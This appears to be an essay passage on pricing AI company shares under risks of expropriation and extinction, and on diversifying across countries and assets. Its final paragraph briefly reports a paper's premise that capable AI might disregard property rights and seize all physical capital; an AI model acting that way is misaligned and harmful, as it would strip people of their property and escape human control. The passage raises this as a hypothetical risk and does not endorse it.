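Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear what AI will do to their wages. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden AI advance that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical investor's share of it, so that the investor consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends jump at the same time. Their shares insure investors only partly against the loss, because investors cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper to Chen's specification.

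If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If the advance also has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

Chen does not model seizure, but it would enter the share-price equation the same way as extinction, because the share pays nothing in either case. A 20% chance that the government would seize only AI shares after the advance would lower their price to 20.5 times dividends and leave other shares at 13.3 times. AI shares would then be about 1.5 times as expensive as others by this measure, instead of twice as expensive. People who bought AI shares as insurance would be hurt more by losing the payout to seizure than to extinction, because they would survive with lower wages.

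Investors who value shares as insurance should accept a lower average return on them. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that firms more exposed to AI earned higher returns. It suggests that part of the gain may have come from investors raising their forecasts as AI advanced. Returns would also be high if investors demanded compensation for the risk of seizure and no seizure occurred. Past returns alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

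*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides the closest evidence on political risk. It sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles into four kinds of AI-risk news, of which only one, labelled misinformation, had a reliable link to returns. Coverage of this kind peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, and Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. Shares that tended to rise with this news earned about half a percentage point more per month than shares that tended to fall with it. This suggests that investors want compensation for uncertain AI policy, a much broader risk than seizure. The data end in 2025, before Sanders proposed taking half of each large AI company. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have estimated how expropriation itself affects share prices.

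### Spreading the risk

Spreading holdings across countries does not reduce an owner's average loss. Someone with equal holdings in ten countries, each with a 2% annual risk of confiscation, still expects to lose 2% a year. But if the seizures are independent, the chance of losing everything within 30 years falls from 45% with one country to about one in 2,700 with ten. If half of each country's risk comes from a single event that would hit all ten, the chance of losing everything is at least 26%.

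Spreading money across countries worked well against past confiscations. An investor who lost 5% of a portfolio in one closed market gave up only about 0.04 percentage points of return a year over 126 years. Diversification may protect investors less well in an AI transition. Dimson and colleagues calculate that American shares are about 62% of the world's stock market value, so even a global index fund depends mainly on one government. If the United States pulled far ahead of other countries and confiscated shares, the holdings that make up the other 38% today might be only a small part of the world's wealth by then.

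Trammell and Patel advise investors to prefer capital that can be moved when a tax or shock may hit the country it is in. They expect moving capital to become easier, because owners can put their new investment elsewhere. When capital earns 5% a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries needs around a decade to have twice as much in one as in the other this way. At 100% a year, the same shift takes less than a year. A government planning a seizure could still act faster, or forbid the transfers beforehand.

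Different types of assets also fail in different ways. Shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% after inflation on several occasions since 1900, but Dimson and colleagues report that a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds never lost more than half. Germany's inflation destroyed the value of bonds but left shareholders with something. Owners can hide gold, but it pays no income, and its price has risen only 1.3% a year after inflation since 1900.

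This kind of protection is expensive if AI shares are the main source of growth. In the boom example, suppose an investor puts half the money into an asset that stays worth 1 and nobody will seize. The investor then has 0.5 instead of nothing after a seizure, but 5.5 instead of 10 if there is a boom and no seizure. The expected value falls from 1.8 to 1.4. A person who would have no wages after the boom might reasonably accept that reduction.

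Spreading ownership among more people, as Bostrom's Open Global Investment would do, could reduce the hazard. If it cut the hazard from 2% to 1%, the share in the first example would rise from 67 to 80, the same value it would have if the hazard stayed at 2% but holders could count on recovering half. But owners with only a little money in each company have less reason to fight for any one of them. England's lenders defended their claims partly because they had so much to lose.

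*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) accepts that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital, but assumes for the rest of its analysis that this will not happen. An owner who fears that outcome cannot escape it by choosing different investments, and can only spend more beforehand.
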